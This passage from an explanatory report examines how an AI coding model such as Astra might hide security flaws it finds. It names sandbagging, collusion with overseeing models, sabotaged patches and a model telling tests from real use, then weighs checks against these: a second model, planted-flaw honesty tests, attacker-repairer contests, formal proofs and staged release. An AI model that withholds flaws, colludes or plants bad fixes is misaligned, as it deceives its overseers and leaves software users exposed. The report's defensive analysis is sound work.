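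These tests measured what Astra can do when instructed, not what it is inclined to do. Results on inclination are more encouraging. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as its predecessor, though this count excludes anything the monitors missed. Together, the results give no sign that Astra withholds flaws it finds in ordinary use, but they suggest that OpenAI might not notice if it did.

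Withholding could also begin by accident. Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated areas when only 1 to 5% of its training data was bad, and that reducing the share of bad data improved its honesty only slightly. Training a model on flawed security reports might therefore also change how the model behaves outside security work. Tests may miss the change because, according to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

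### Checking with a second model

One remedy is to have a second model search the same code. In the example, an honest and independent model that found 95% of flaws would find about 90 of the 95 that the first model withheld. It would also find most of the 50 that the first model missed, leaving an outside attacker with one or two usable flaws. Even a weaker model that found half of the flaws would reduce the withheld flaws from 95 to about 48 and the flaws an attacker could use from 29 to about 15. A laboratory could therefore check a newer model with an older one that it trusts more.

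How much the second model helps depends on how independent it is of the first. A copy of the first might withhold the same 95 flaws and leave the total unchanged. Two models from one company may share training data and therefore faults. A competitor's model would be more independent, but it would need access to the laboratory's secret code. The models might also collude, and OpenAI lists collusion with overseeing models among the behaviours it is researching.

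DARPA's contest used planted flaws to measure skill. A laboratory could also use them to measure honesty, by giving the same model an attack exercise and an audit. If the model exploited 95 of 100 planted flaws in the exercise but reported only 85 in the audit, it probably withheld about ten. The test fails if the model recognises planted flaws and reports those while withholding real ones.

Liu and colleagues propose repeated contests between an attacking agent and a repairing agent, and report that these raise the rate of successful repairs. The contests could also expose flaws that the repairing agent withheld, because the attacking agent could find and exploit them. The two agents should use different models, because an attacking agent that shared the repairing agent's unwanted aim might leave the same flaws alone.

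If none of these checks is possible, a laboratory can assume the worst. OpenAI suggests using a cautious upper estimate of a model's ability when the model may be sandbagging. For security audits, that would mean assuming the model may know about flaws it did not report, and relying on narrow permissions and monitoring as if some flaws were still unfixed.

### Finding, exploiting, fixing and proving

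The verdict on "AI hacking skill" becomes clearer when the skill is divided by what each part produces.

| Skill | Who gains most | Can people check the result without trusting the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Whichever side acts on them first | They can check each report, but not whether the list is complete |
| Exploiting flaws | Mostly attackers | Yes, because an exploit either works or fails |
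| Fixing flaws | Mostly defenders | Partly, because tests can miss a bad or sabotaged fix |
| Proving code correct | Mostly defenders | Yes, for the properties the proof covers |

The argument that AI skill reduces risk is weakest for exploiting flaws. Defenders use exploits to confirm that flaws are real and to decide which to fix first, but a simple demonstration is often enough. Attackers need a finished exploit, and so does an AI agent trying to get past a restriction.

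Fixing is the safest of the four for an aligned model. A misaligned model that writes fixes can do more harm than one that only reports flaws, because it can add new flaws. The middle loss-of-control tier in OpenAI's legal framework describes this danger. Bad patches can pass every automatic check even when the model has no known intention to deceive, as the DARPA contest data showed.

Proving code correct depends least on whether the model is aligned. The developer writes a precise rule, for instance that a patient's account can open only letters addressed to that patient. The model writes a mathematical proof that the program follows the rule, and a small, well-tested checker verifies every step. A dishonest model can fail to produce a proof, but it can't get a false one past a correct checker. If the proof rules out all memory-safety flaws in a program, there are none for the model to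 withhold.

A proof shows only that a program follows the rules someone wrote for it, and those rules can be incomplete. A company that forgot to check whose letter a patient was opening might also have forgotten to write the rule requiring that check. A misaligned model that also wrote the rules could leave out the one that mattered. Proofs also take a lot of work for large, old programs, and they don't prevent an employee from giving away a password.

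### Training and releasing the parts separately

The evidence so far suggests that developers can make a model better at one part of the skill than another, but can't easily give it one part without the rest. Z.ai's specialised training brought GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models at finding known flaws, but it remained well behind at writing exploits. Such gaps may not last. GPT-5.5 completed 40.7% of the steps on ExploitBench in the American government's test, and a few months later Astra scored 100%, according to OpenAI. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data had included some of the answers, but the model also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a newer set of flaws.

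Anthropic's researchers expect exploiting and patching to improve together, and the repair contests are another reason to think so. If the contests improve repairs, as Liu and colleagues found, a developer that wants the best repairing agent has a reason to build a good attacking one. Proof writing may be easier to train by itself, since a proof checker gives a clear signal without any attack. But a model that can prove a program is safe has to understand the program well, and that understanding would also help it find where a proof fails.

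Separate release is more practical. When OpenAI launched Astra, it planned to offer the advanced cyber skills first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through its access programme, Daybreak Blue. Other customers get the same model with stricter refusals and filters, and accounts OpenAI considers risky face even tighter restrictions. Only the safeguards differ, because the model has all the skills in every case. The separation works against most outsiders while the weights stay secret, but it ends if somebody steals or publishes them.

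The separation does not address misalignment, because a model that refuses to write an exploit for a customer can still write one to pursue its own goals.

A developer can separate the skills more completely by keeping the model private and releasing only its work. The developer could search important software, then give the owners fixes and proofs without giving anyone the ability to make exploits. This would reach fewer programs than general access, and the developer's own model would still need checking. Fixes would also still show attackers where the flaws had been. A proof that a program is free of some kind of flaw gives attackers nothing to exploit, but a failed attempt at a proof can reveal a flaw, so the developer would have to keep failed attempts secret until the owner had repaired the code.
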